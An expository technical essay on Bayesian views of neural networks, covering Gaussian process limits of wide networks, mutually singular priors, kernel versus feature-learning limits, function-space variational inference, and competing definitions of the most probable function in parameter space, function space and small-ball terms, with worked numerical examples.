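A distribution over functions also has to describe the outputs at several inputs jointly. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, collect the outputs at any finite list of inputs into one vector. Each hidden unit adds an independent random vector to it, so the multivariate central limit theorem applies and the outputs become jointly Gaussian. Removing an input from the list gives the distribution for the shorter list, so the distributions are consistent. Kolmogorov's theorem then guarantees a single probability measure on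 functions that matches them all.

This measure has mean zero, and its covariance, or kernel, is

K(x, x′) = average of σ(wx + b)σ(wx′ + b) over random w and b

For ReLU units, the average has a known formula, which gives K(0, 0) = 0.5, K(1, 1) = 1 and K(0, 1) = 0.534, so the outputs at 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.76. The two outputs have the same sign in 77 per cent of these random networks, compared with 50 per cent if they were independent. The limit is a legitimate prior, but it strongly favours some functions over others.

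Conditioning on data is also easy. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) uses the standard formulas for the posterior, which require only the kernel and some linear algebra. If we observe that f(1) = 1, then f(0) has posterior mean 0.534/1 = 0.534. Its variance falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.534² = 0.215, so its standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.46.

Deeper networks need a more careful proof, because the inputs to later layers are only approximately Gaussian at finite width. Lee and colleagues take the layer widths to infinity one at a time, while Matthews and colleagues take them to infinity together, for any activation function that grows at most linearly. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) extends the result to other standard architectures with a linear output layer.

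The Gaussian process approximation can be good at finite width. Matthews and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with finite networks, using asymptotically exact sampling from the networks' posteriors. The two agreed closely on five of six datasets, though the test was restricted to small problems because sampling was slow. Outputs of a finite network share hidden units, so data about one output can be informative about another. The infinite-width limit loses this connection because, as Lee and colleagues note, its outputs are independent.

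### What the limit does not preserve

These theorems establish convergence in distribution, which doesn't always preserve statements that hold with probability one. For example, a number chosen uniformly at random from 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 converges in distribution to a uniform number on [0, 1]. The chosen number is rational with probability one for every n, but the uniform number is rational with probability zero.

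The same happens with networks. With probability one, a random network from the example above has exactly n kinks and is straight between them, but in the infinite-width limit the probability of drawing a function with finitely many kinks is zero. Matthews and colleagues restrict their theorem to countably many inputs, and they point out that it therefore doesn't cover continuity, boundedness or differentiability.

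Even among infinitely wide networks, probability-one statements can depend on tiny details of the prior. Two measures are equivalent if they give probability zero to the same sets. Many pairs of measures are neither equivalent nor mutually singular, such as the uniform distributions on [0, 2] and [1, 3]. But the Feldman–Hájek theorem shows that any two Gaussian measures are either equivalent or mutually singular.

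Suppose a random function has infinitely many independent Gaussian coordinates, such as the coefficients of a sine series, each scaled to have variance 1. Multiplying the function by 1.1 raises every variance to 1.21. We can tell the two cases apart by averaging the squares of the first k coordinates and checking whether the result is above 1.1.

| Coordinates | Mean square, variance 1 | Mean square, variance 1.21 | Distance of the threshold from each mean, in standard deviations |
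|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 ± 0.045 | 1.21 ± 0.054 | 2.2 and 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 ± 0.014 | 1.21 ± 0.017 | 7.1 and 6.4 |

With 1,000 coordinates, the test is wrong about 2 per cent of the time, and with 10,000 it is wrong less than once in ten billion. With infinitely many coordinates, the law of large numbers implies that the mean square equals 1 in one case and 1.21 in the other with probability one, so the two measures are mutually singular.

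By the theorem, two mean-zero Gaussian measures with independent coordinates and non-zero variances are equivalent exactly when the squared differences between their variance ratios and 1 have a finite sum. If every ratio is 1.21, each coordinate adds 0.21² to the sum, so the sum is infinite and the measures are not equivalent. If the nth ratio is 1 + 1/n, the sum is finite and the measures are equivalent.

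The same effect appears as networks get wider. In the ReLU example, the sum of the squared changes in slope between x = 0 and x = 1 has mean 0.41 and standard deviation 2.0/√n. If the output weights have standard deviation 1.1 instead of 1, the sum has mean 0.50 and standard deviation 2.4/√n. The two distributions of this sum overlap heavily at width 100 but are almost perfectly separable at width 1,000,000. The two induced priors are equivalent at any finite width, because the two Gaussians over the weights are equivalent, and they become mutually singular only in the infinite-width limit.

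Yet these priors lead to almost the same predictions. Multiplying a kernel by 1.21 doesn't change the posterior mean when the data are free of noise, and it widens the posterior standard deviation by only 10 per cent. The prior probability that f(1) lies between −1 and 1 changes from 68 to 64 per cent. Statements about a finite set of inputs are therefore much less sensitive to the prior than one might expect of mutually singular priors. Some probability-one statements, such as continuity, also hold under both priors, because multiplying a continuous function by 1.1 leaves it continuous.

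### The Cameron–Martin space

Adding a fixed function to every draw can also produce a singular measure. The Cameron–Martin space of a Gaussian measure is the set of functions that one can add without this happening. Klebanov and Wacker (2022), in *Maximum a posteriori estimators in ℓ^p are well-defined for diagonal Gaussian priors*, study priors with independent coordinates, for which this set has a simple description. If the nth coordinate has standard deviation σₙ, a shift h with coordinates h₁, h₂, … belongs to the space when

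(h₁/σ₁)² + (h₂/σ₂)² + (h₃/σ₃)² + …

is finite. The square root of this sum is the Cameron–Martin norm. Klebanov and Wacker define a most probable function by comparing the probabilities of small balls, and they prove that such functions are exactly those that minimise a certain expression containing this norm.

The tiny shift applied to the uniform sine series in an earlier section is harmless when the coefficients are Gaussian. Here the nth coefficient has standard deviation 1/n² and is again shifted by 0.001/n³. The squared ratios of shift to standard deviation sum to 0.000001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.0000016, so the shifted measure is equivalent to the original. A shift of 0.001/n^2.5 instead gives 0.000001 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite, so the measures are mutually singular. But no experiment could detect this singularity, because separating the measures by even two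 standard deviations would require the harmonic sum to reach 4 million, which takes about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ coefficients.

A random draw from the measure almost surely lies outside the measure's Cameron–Martin space. The nth coordinate of a draw is σₙzₙ, where zₙ is a standard Gaussian, so the squared Cameron–Martin norm is z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + …. The first k terms add up to about k, so the sum grows without limit. This is the infinite-dimensional version of the earlier example, in which a million Gaussian weights lay about 1,000 from the peak of their density.

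The posterior mean, by contrast, lies in this space. After observing f(1) = 1 in the ReLU example, the posterior mean at x is K(x, 1)/K(1, 1), which has Cameron–Martin norm 1, while almost every function drawn from the posterior has infinite norm. The average prediction of infinitely wide networks can therefore be smooth in a way that almost none of the individual networks are.

### Why the limit depends on scaling

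The choice to divide by √n rather than n affects the prior. If the hidden units contribute terms with random signs and variance 1, the sum of 10,000 such terms is typically about 100 in size. Dividing by √n, which is 100, gives initial outputs of about 1, while dividing by n gives outputs of about 0.01. As the width grows, the prior induced by dividing by √n approaches a Gaussian process, while the prior induced by dividing by n collapses onto the zero function.

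Training can still move the output far from zero by changing many terms in the same direction. If the sum is divided by √n, each of the 10,000 terms needs to change by only about 0.01 to change the output by about 1. If it is divided by n, each term needs to change by about 1, which requires a substantial change in what the hidden unit computes.

| At width 10,000 | Divide by √n | Divide by n |
|---|---|---|
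| Typical output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change per term that moves the output by 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Induced prior at infinite width | Gaussian process | Zero function only |

Dividing by √n gives the neural tangent scaling, and dividing by n gives the mean-field scaling. Under the mean-field scaling, each weight's gradient is about 1/n, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n. With a constant learning rate, any fixed number of training steps would leave the function unchanged at infinite width.

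### Kernel limits and feature-learning limits

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classify a large family of such choices. They scale the learning rate, along with each layer's initial weights and a fixed multiplier on those weights, by powers of the width. They exclude unstable choices, where the network's values grow without bound, and trivial ones, where the function never changes.

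Each remaining choice in Yang and Hu's family gives either a kernel limit or a feature-learning limit, and they prove that none gives both. In a kernel limit, the hidden features (the values of the last hidden layer) stay as they were at initialisation, and an error on one training example changes the function by a fixed kernel multiplied by the size of the error signal. In a feature-learning limit, the hidden features change during training.

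The theorem covers fully connected networks with tanh units or a smooth approximation of ReLU, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with width. It can fail outside these conditions. For example, when only the first layer of a linear network with one hidden layer is trained, the network's features change but it still follows a fixed kernel.

The standard parametrisation, a common default in software, gives a kernel limit because its learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the network's width, to keep training stable. Ordinary finite networks can still learn features, but their infinitely wide limit under this scaling does not include feature learning.

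Yang and Hu propose the maximal-update parametrisation, which lets every layer change as much as possible without the values blowing up. At initialisation, the input weights have a size that doesn't depend on the width n, the weights between hidden layers have size 1/√n, and the output weights have size 1/n. With one hidden layer, this is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

They compared the limits on Word2Vec, a method that represents words by vectors learned from text. In the kernel limit, the vectors for US cities and states remained essentially random. In the feature-learning limit, the two groups separated, and the infinitely wide network did better than both the kernel limit and finite networks. Finite networks approached its performance as they got wider. A claim about most networks under the Gaussian process prior may therefore be of little use for understanding networks that depend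 on learned features.

A feature-learning limit always starts at the zero function. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) studies scalings that behave similarly, in that the inputs to every hidden layer after the first vanish at initialisation. Under suitable conditions, networks with these scalings still learn features in every layer after the first training step.

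The collapsed prior omits information that matters for training. Yang and Hu describe two infinitely wide networks that both compute the zero function. One has just been initialised, and a typical training step changes its output. In the other, earlier training has pushed every ReLU unit into the range where it outputs zero, so further steps have no effect. The two networks therefore train differently even with the same data and learning rate. This cannot happen in a kernel limit, where the current function and the training settings determine the next function.

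The meaning of a typical trained network also differs between the two limits. In the neural tangent limit, networks with different initial weights learn different functions. With squared error, these functions follow a Gaussian distribution, and a typical trained network is a draw from it. In a feature-learning limit, every random initialisation leads to the same function after a given number of steps, provided the data and their order are fixed, so there is no spread for a Bayesian posterior to match. Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that larger language models agree more across seeds is compatible with this, but it doesn't test the theorem, which concerns width alone.

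### Why training differs from the posterior in a kernel limit

The neural tangent limit allows an exact comparison between the functions that training finds and the Bayesian posterior. The neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x. It is the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the weights. Suppose we train on a single example, f(1) = 1, with squared error and very small steps until the fit is exact. If f₀ is the function before training, the output at 0 becomes

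f₀(0) + [Θ(0, 1)/Θ(1, 1)] × [1 − f₀(1)]

If we train only the output weights, Θ equals K, and the correction factor is 0.534. This factor best predicts f₀(0) from f₀(1), so the remaining randomness in the result is independent of f₀(1), and the result's distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) explains that, in general, drawing random weights and then training the last layer samples from the posterior.

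Training the hidden weights as well adds their gradients to the kernel. In the example, Θ(1, 1) becomes 2 and Θ(0, 1) becomes 0.909, so the factor drops to 0.455.

| Output at 0, given f(1) = 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior | 0.534 | 0.463 |
| Training the output weights only | 0.534 | 0.463 |
| Training all weights | 0.455 | 0.470 |

The trained networks have a different mean and a slightly wider spread. The extra variance, (0.534 − 0.455)², arises because training does not remove all the randomness in f₀(1). The gap is small in this example, but no general result guarantees that it stays small with other data and architectures.

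According to *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), a survey, no choice of prior covariance makes the trained distribution a posterior in general. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) gives an exception when K and Θ are multiples of each other. The same paper modifies training so that it produces a true posterior. The prior covariance is then Θ, not the kernel K that random weights induce, as *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) notes. In the example, this posterior has the same mean as ordinary training, 0.455, but a standard deviation of 0.77.

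### Infinite divergences between priors

Researchers often want to replace a network's induced prior with a Gaussian process that they understand better, then find the distribution over networks that best approximates the resulting posterior. This requires a measure of how far apart two distributions over functions are, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from Q to P is the average of ln(Q/P) over draws from Q, where Q/P is the ratio of their densities. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under P.

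In *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) prove that this happens under very general conditions. For the usual activation functions, the outputs that a network with k weights can produce at k + 1 inputs form a set of zero volume. A non-degenerate Gaussian process has a density at arbitrarily large sets of inputs, so for a suitable choice of inputs it assigns this set probability zero. The network's prior assigns it probability one, so the two measures are mutually singular and the KL divergence is infinite in both directions.

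The divergence between two priors can be infinite even when they are close, as a model with one weight shows. Let f(x) = w, with w drawn from a standard Gaussian, so that the outputs at any two inputs are equal. Compare it with a Gaussian process whose values at two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.99. The process's two values typically differ by about 0.14, but they are exactly equal with probability zero, so the divergence is infinite. It would still be infinite with a correlation of 0.999999.

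The problem also affects pairs of finite networks. Burt and colleagues show that two ReLU networks with one hidden layer and different widths have mutually singular priors if their weights have densities. With probability one, a network with 10 hidden units has exactly 10 kinks along a line through input space, and a network with 11 units has exactly 11.

An infinite divergence makes the method useless because every candidate network distribution gets the same infinite score. Yet finite models can approximate Gaussian processes well, and Burt and colleagues point to established methods that do this. They conclude that approximating functions needs a different objective.

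### How to get finite comparisons

One solution is to give the prior and the approximation the same architecture. Mapping weights to functions cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the distributions over functions is at most the divergence between the distributions over weights. It can be much smaller. For example, if f(x) = w²x, Gaussians over w with means 1 and −1 and variance 1 have a divergence of 2 but induce the same distribution over functions. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) relies on this bound. However, requiring the same architecture rules out most Gaussian process priors.

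Another solution is to compare the distributions at a limited number of inputs. The full divergence is the least upper bound of the divergences on finite sets of inputs. The divergence can therefore be finite on each small set and still grow without limit as we add inputs. In the example with variances 1 and 1.21, each coordinate adds about 0.0085 to the divergence from the first measure to the second, so the total is about 8.5 for 1,000 coordinates and 85 for 10,000.

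Burt and colleagues tested a method of this kind, which replaces the largest value with an average over randomly chosen sets of inputs. They used linear regression, where the exact posterior is known, and one experiment had 20 weights and 40 noisy observations. All the approximate methods overfitted to some extent. With a fixed set of inputs, the penalty restrains only weight changes that affect the outputs at those inputs. Drawing new inputs at every step gave the approximation closest to the true posterior, but it still underestimated the full divergence.

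In *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) start from an ordinary Gaussian over weights and reweight it towards settings whose outputs at chosen inputs are plausible under a preferred distribution. This avoids comparing two measures on functions. The result is still a prior over finitely many weights, so it is well defined, but it depends on the chosen inputs and does not directly constrain the function elsewhere.

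Another option is to change the divergence itself, as *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) does. For Gaussian measures, one can add a small variance γ in every direction before comparing them. For example, we can compare the Gaussian sine series with standard deviations 1/n² to the same series multiplied by 1.1. With γ = 0.0001, only about the first ten coefficients are large enough to matter, and the divergence is 0.07. With γ = 0.00000001, about a hundred matter, and the divergence is 0.73. The divergence grows without limit as γ approaches zero, so a reported value means little unless γ is also given.

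Finite resolution works in a similar way. Suppose we can measure each output only with some independent Gaussian error. For the one-weight model and the process with correlation 0.99, the divergence at two inputs is then finite:

| Standard deviation of the error | KL divergence from the model to the process |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 4.1 |
| 0 | Infinite |

The two priors are nearly interchangeable at these inputs if errors of 0.1 don't matter for the task, but they are easy to tell apart if errors of 0.001 matter. Any claim that a finite network's prior is close to its infinite limit should therefore state the chosen resolution.

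Matthews and colleagues measured how close random networks were to their Gaussian process limit with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that doesn't depend on density ratios. It compares the averages of many test functions under the two distributions. If the test functions are smooth, small changes in the outputs change these averages only slightly, so the distance can shrink towards zero as the width grows, even though the KL divergence is infinite at every finite width.

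## What "the most probable function" can mean

With finitely many functions, the most probable one has the highest posterior probability. For the single neuron in the first section, it was a constant function with probability ¾. With real-valued outputs, any single function usually has probability zero, so no function is the most probable. One can instead compare densities, over the weights or over the outputs, or compare the probabilities of small regions around each function, but these methods can give different answers.

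### The most probable weights

Weight decay, the common practice of penalising the sum of squared weights, amounts to searching for the weights with the highest posterior density under a Gaussian parameter prior. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior density, up to a constant. Qiu and colleagues call this search parameter-space MAP. Penalising the absolute values of the weights corresponds in the same way to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

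The function these weights compute need not have the highest density among functions. One of Qiu and colleagues' examples is a curve made of bumps with fixed shapes and heights e^θ, where each θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. Before any data arrive, the density of one bump's θ peaks at 0, which gives a height of 1. By the change-of-variables formula, the density of the height h = e^θ is p(θ)/h, which peaks at h = e^(−1.44), or about 0.24. Both densities describe the same random bump, but the "most probable" heights they give differ by a factor of about four.

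A suitable change of coordinates can make any weight setting the most probable one. To select the value θ₀ for a weight θ, we can describe the weight by ψ = (θ − θ₀)³. The prior density of ψ is p(θ)/[3(θ − θ₀)²], which is infinite at θ₀ if p(θ₀) is not zero. If the likelihood is not zero there either, the posterior density is also infinite, so MAP estimation in ψ returns θ₀ whatever the training data. Doing the same for every weight lets us select any network.

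Qiu and colleagues tested a milder change, ψ = 1/θ, on a curve built from many small bumps with Gaussian weights. In terms of θ, the prior density of ψ is proportional to θ²e^(−θ²/2), which is zero at θ = 0 and highest at θ = ±√2. With the same data and probabilistic model, MAP estimation favoured small weights when done in θ but weights away from zero when done in ψ, which produced a less smooth curve.

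The problem also arises without new coordinates. For the slope model s = ab, the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (5, 0.05) compute the same function, but a standard Gaussian prior gives the first pair a density about 209,000 times higher. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes more generally that if a quantity can change while the function stays the same, it is a property of the chosen weights, not of the function. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) finds this flaw in approximate posteriors for neural networks. It proposes drawing samples with a random process that follows a suitable metric, which improved the fit to the posterior in the paper's experiments.

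*Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) treats the dependence on coordinates as a subtle issue that disappears in a given application once one divides the parameter space into meaningful cells. But the choice of cells determines the answer. In the bump example, the most probable height is near 1 with small cells of equal width in θ, and near 0.24 with small cells of equal width in h. The paper considers it a more fundamental fault to judge evidence by the posterior density alone.

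### The density of a function's outputs

In 1993, David Wolpert proposed maximising the density of the network's outputs at a finite list of evaluation inputs. Suppose the network has P weights and one output, and there are M evaluation inputs. Let J(θ) be the P × P matrix whose entry in row i and column j is

(∂f/∂θᵢ) × (∂f/∂θⱼ), summed over the evaluation inputs

Each weight setting gives a list of M outputs, which is a point in M-dimensional space. As the weights vary, these points trace out a P-dimensional surface. A tiny cube of weights with side ε has volume εᴾ, and the network maps it to a tiny slanted box on the surface with P-dimensional volume εᴾ√det J(θ). The box contains the same probability as the cube, so the density on the surface is p(θ)/√det J(θ). Taking logarithms and adding the log-likelihood gives the quantity to maximise:

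log-likelihood + log p(θ) − ½ log det J(θ)

The derivation requires M to be at least P, and it assumes that different weight settings give different outputs, apart from symmetries such as reordering the hidden units.

This is function-space MAP, and its result does not depend on the coordinates. A change of coordinates multiplies p(θ) and √det J(θ) by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. In the bump example, √det J(θ) is proportional to h, so we maximize p(θ)/h and get a height of 0.24, whether we describe the bump by θ or by h.

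Qiu and colleagues extend the method to infinitely many evaluation inputs by replacing the sum in J(θ) with an average over a distribution of inputs, called the evaluation distribution. The density remains well defined because the surface still has only P dimensions.

### The evaluation distribution as a choice of geometry

A density on a surface depends on how we measure area, and here the measure of area depends on the evaluation inputs. The squared distance between two functions is their squared difference averaged over the evaluation distribution, so differences at inputs outside that distribution don't affect the distance. For an image classifier, Qiu and colleagues suggest an evaluation distribution that covers only natural images.

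This choice can change which function is most probable. Suppose a network with one weight w outputs e^w when its input is negative and e^(−w) when it is positive, and w has a standard Gaussian prior. If a share q of the evaluation inputs is negative, then

J(w) = q e^(2w) + (1 − q) e^(−2w)

| Evaluation inputs | Most probable w | Output at negative inputs | Output at positive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
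| All negative | −1 | 0.37 | 2.72 |
| Half negative, half positive | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All positive | 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 |

The parameter prior is the same in every row, and there are no data. The evaluation distribution matters because the possible functions form a curve. If we plot the two outputs against each other, they lie on a hyperbola, because their product is always 1. Giving more weight to negative inputs stretches the plane in one direction, which lengthens some parts of the hyperbola more than others, changing the density along it. If the functions formed a straight line or a flat surface, every part would stretch equally and the peak would stay where it was. Function-space MAP removes the dependence on coordinates, but for most networks it introduces a dependence on the evaluation distribution.

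Qiu and colleagues first tested the exact method on a model with sine and cosine waves at 100 frequencies, where each wave has a coefficient tanh θᵢ. They drew the true θᵢ from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10 and used the same Gaussian as the prior. Compared with parameter-space MAP, function-space MAP found functions with much higher posterior density, reached flatter minima, and had lower test error across a wide range of training set sizes.

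The setup favoured function-space MAP. The Gaussian is so wide that each coefficient has a 79 per cent chance of exceeding 0.99 in absolute value. Without any data, parameter-space MAP still sets every coefficient to zero, while function-space MAP puts them all extremely close to 1 or −1.

Test error fell as the method used more evaluation inputs, up to 200, the minimum needed to resolve the fastest wave, and then levelled off. The method performed best when the evaluation inputs had the same distribution as the test inputs. When the assumed noise was ten times the true noise, function-space MAP underfitted badly, while parameter-space MAP was relatively stable.

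### How symmetries make the density infinite

If det J(θ) is zero at some weight setting, the density there is infinite. That setting maximises the posterior density whatever the data, unless its prior density or likelihood is zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that det J(θ) is zero exactly when some small change to the weights leaves the outputs unchanged, to first order, at every input the evaluation distribution covers.

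They also prove that symmetries create such points. Let S be a linear map of the weights, other than the identity, that never changes the function, so that f_θ = f_Sθ for every θ. Then det J(θ) is zero at every θ that S leaves unchanged. Differentiating both sides at such a point shows that a step d and the transformed step Sd have the same first-order effect on the outputs, so d − Sd has none. Since S is not the identity, d − Sd is nonzero for some d, which makes det J(θ) zero.

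In the network a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x), swapping the hidden units doesn't change the weights when w₁ = w₂ and a₁ = a₂. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same tiny amount then has no first-order effect on the output. The function computed by a network with two identical hidden units therefore has infinite density, however badly it fits the data. Nearly all networks have this problem because they have hidden units that can be swapped.

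Rescaling symmetries cause a different problem, because they make det J(θ) zero everywhere. In that case, Qiu and colleagues replace the determinant with the product of the non-zero eigenvalues. They write that scaling symmetries then create no special optimum, but the correction still fails for the slope model. If the evaluation inputs have a mean square of 1, the only non-zero eigenvalue is a² + b², so the correction term is −½ ln(a² + b²), which grows without limit as both weights approach zero. The symmetry responsible is flipping the signs of both weights, which leaves only a = b = 0 unchanged.

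We can also calculate the density of this model's slope directly. If a and b are uniform on [−1, 1], the density at s is ½ ln(1/|s|), which is infinite at s = 0. Suppose we measure the output at x = 1 and get 0.5, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05. The likelihood at slope 0 is e⁻⁵⁰ times the likelihood at slope 0.5, but still positive, so the posterior density at 0 remains infinite. The zero function is therefore the "most probable function", even though the posterior probability of a slope between −0.1 and 0.1 is less than 10⁻¹⁴. Near zero, the posterior density exceeds its value at 0.5 only for slopes smaller in absolute value than 10 to the power −10²¹.

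### The repair and its results

Qiu and colleagues repair the method by adding a small constant ε to the diagonal of J(θ), which makes its determinant positive. They justify this by replacing the single most probable function with a narrow distribution around it, over which the average of log det J(θ) is finite.

In the slope example, ε = 10⁻⁶ gives zero weights an advantage of 6.9 over a = b = 0.71 in the correction term. This is too small to offset the loss of 50 in log-likelihood, so the method selects a slope close to 0.5. With ε = 10⁻⁵⁰, the advantage would be 57.6 and the method would select the zero function again. Adding a constant to the diagonal also makes the answer depend on the coordinates again, as damping the Fisher information matrix does.

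Calculating the determinant requires too much computation for a large network, as Rudner and colleagues also point out. When ε is much larger than the eigenvalues of J(θ), however, log det(J(θ) + εI) is approximately a constant plus the trace of J(θ) divided by ε. One can estimate the trace by adding small random noise to the weights and measuring how much the outputs change. The resulting method, which Qiu and colleagues call L-MAP, is ordinary training with weight decay plus a penalty on the network's sensitivity to weight changes.

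L-MAP differs greatly from the original idea of finding the function with the highest density, because its penalty depends on the parameterisation. In the slope model, the trace of J(θ) is a² + b², which is half the sharpness measure that Dinh and colleagues' rescaling changed from 1 to 50. The experiments on neural networks therefore test this penalty rather than the original idea.

Qiu and colleagues compared L-MAP with parameter-space MAP on eight small regression datasets, using networks with three hidden layers of 256 units. L-MAP had lower test error on seven of the eight, though some differences were small. On a concrete-strength dataset, for example, the error was 0.272 with parameter-space MAP and 0.261 with L-MAP, with standard errors of 0.016 and 0.013. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy was 95.4 per cent with parameter-space MAP and 95.6 per cent with L-MAP,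 each with a standard error of 0.1. The confidence of L-MAP's predictions often matched their accuracy more closely. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two kinds of MAP matters less when there is no well-motivated prior.

They also checked which kind comes closer to the posterior mean, the average of all functions weighted by their posterior probability. This average is the same whether computed over weights or functions, so it needs no choice of coordinates or evaluation distribution. In the model with bumps, function-space MAP was closer only when the parameter prior was wide.

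Qiu and colleagues question whether the dependence on the choice of parameters is a serious problem in practice. Practitioners do not reparameterise their networks during training, and the field has developed its models and training methods around the standard parameterisations. This is a reasonable defence of weight decay as a tool, since a penalty can work well without a probabilistic interpretation, but it does not support the claim that weight decay finds the most probable function.

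### Comparing small balls

A Gaussian process prior, such as the infinite-width limit of a network, is not supported on a finite-dimensional surface, so there is no area or volume with which to define a density. *Sparsity-Promoting and Edge-Preserving Maximum a Posteriori Estimators in Non-Parametric Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Agapiou, Burger and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual alternative, which is to draw a ball of radius r around each function, compare the probabilities of the balls, and let r shrink to zero. Each probability usually tends to zero, but the ratio of two of them can have a limit.

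A most probable function, or mode, has two common definitions, both based on the probabilities of balls of radius r as r shrinks to 0. A function u is a strong mode if the probability of the ball around u, divided by the highest probability of any ball of radius r, tends to 1. It is a weak mode if, for every fixed function v, the probability of the ball around v divided by that of the ball around u is at most 1 in the limit. Kretschmann (2023), in *Are Minimizers of the Onsager-Machlup Functional Strong Posterior Modes?*, explains that the definitions differ in the order of two operations, taking the limit and choosing the ball to compare with u's. The strong definition uses the most probable ball at each radius, whose centre can move as r shrinks, while the weak definition uses one fixed centre at a time. Every strong mode is therefore a weak mode.

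The Onsager–Machlup functional I takes over the role of the negative log-density. It assigns a number to each function in some set so that, as r shrinks,

probability of the ball around u / probability of the ball around v → e^(I(v) − I(u))

A lower value of I means a more probable function. Ayanbayev, Klebanov and colleagues (2021) prove in *Γ-convergence of Onsager–Machlup functionals* that the weak modes are exactly the functions that minimise I, provided the balls around all functions outside the set become negligible in comparison.

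For a finite network, comparing functions by the probability of small balls around them reduces to function-space MAP as the radius r shrinks. If we measure distance over the evaluation distribution, the weights whose functions lie within r of f_θ fill a small ellipsoid and its copies under reordering of the hidden units. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to rᴾ/√det J(θ), so the ratio of two ball probabilities tends to the ratio of their values of p(θ)/√det J(θ).

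The density is infinite where det J(θ) is zero because the probability of a small ball there shrinks more slowly than rᴾ. That probability is roughly proportional to r^(2λ), where λ is the learning coefficient, so at small enough r, balls around the functions with the lowest λ are more probable than balls around any others, however badly those functions fit.

### Modes under a Gaussian prior

For a Gaussian measure with mean zero, I(u) is half the squared Cameron–Martin norm of u. In the Gaussian sine series whose nth coefficient has standard deviation 1/n², sin(πx) has norm 1 and sin(3πx) has norm 9. A small ball around sin(πx) therefore has 0.61 times the probability of a ball of the same radius around the zero function, and for sin(3πx) the ratio is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

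Adding data is straightforward. Let Φ(u) be the misfit, which is the negative log-likelihood of u. If Φ is continuous, it hardly varies within a tiny ball, so Bayes' rule multiplies the ball's prior probability by approximately e^(−Φ(u)), up to a constant. For the posterior, then,

I(u) = Φ(u) + ½ × (Cameron–Martin norm of u)²

This is the function-space counterpart of weight decay. Suppose we observe a value of 1 at x = 1, with noise of variance 0.25, and use the ReLU kernel K from the previous section. The function that minimises I is then 0.8 × K(x, 1), which equals 0.8 at x = 1 and 0.43 at x = 0. It is also the posterior mean, because the posterior is Gaussian.

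Proving that the minimisers are strong modes took several attempts. Masoumeh Dashti and colleagues published a proof in 2013, but Klebanov and Wacker list several gaps. For example, the proof assumed that for each radius, some ball of that radius has the highest probability, but some measures have no such ball. Klebanov and Wacker gave a corrected proof for Hilbert spaces, where distance comes from an inner product. Kretschmann extended the result to misfits with no lower bound, which arise when the data themselves are infinite-dimensional. Under mild conditions on the misfit, the posterior has at least one strong mode, and its strong modes are exactly the minimisers of I.

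Any such mode has a finite Cameron–Martin norm, so it belongs to a set with prior probability zero. Since the posterior has a density with respect to the prior, this set also has posterior probability zero. Ayanbayev and colleagues warn against assuming that the measure concentrates where I is finite. Their example is Brownian motion, a Gaussian process that models the path of a particle in a fluid. Its most probable path is the constant zero, but with probability one a random path has no slope at any point.

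Agapiou and colleagues study Besov priors, whose coefficients follow a Laplace distribution instead of a Gaussian. The modes then minimise the misfit plus a weighted sum of absolute values of the coefficients, which favours functions with few non-zero coefficients and sharp edges. Penalising the total variation of a function, the sum of all its rises and falls, has a similar effect on a fixed grid. But Agapiou and colleagues note that the corresponding prior has no sensible limit as the grid gets finer. Depending on its scaling, the posterior mean either diverges or approaches the estimate from a kind of Brownian motion, which has no preference for sharp edges.

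### Where the definitions fail or disagree

Shrinking balls still require a choice of distance. With a Gaussian prior on continuous functions, the largest gap between two graphs and the root-mean-square gap give the same functional I. But Ayanbayev and colleagues show that in general the choice can matter, even between two distances that always agree to within a constant factor. In the bump example, the most probable height is 1 if balls are measured in θ and 0.24 if they are measured in h.

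Some simple distributions have no mode of either kind. Let a number between 0 and 1 have density 2(1 − x), which is highest at 0. Half of any ball around 0 lies below 0 and contains no probability, so a ball of small radius r has probability of about 2r. A ball of the same radius around 0.1 has probability 3.6r, so 0 is not a mode. No other point u is a mode either, because the density is higher at u/2. A more lenient definition lets the centre of the ball move towards the mode as r shrinks, which makes 0 a mode.

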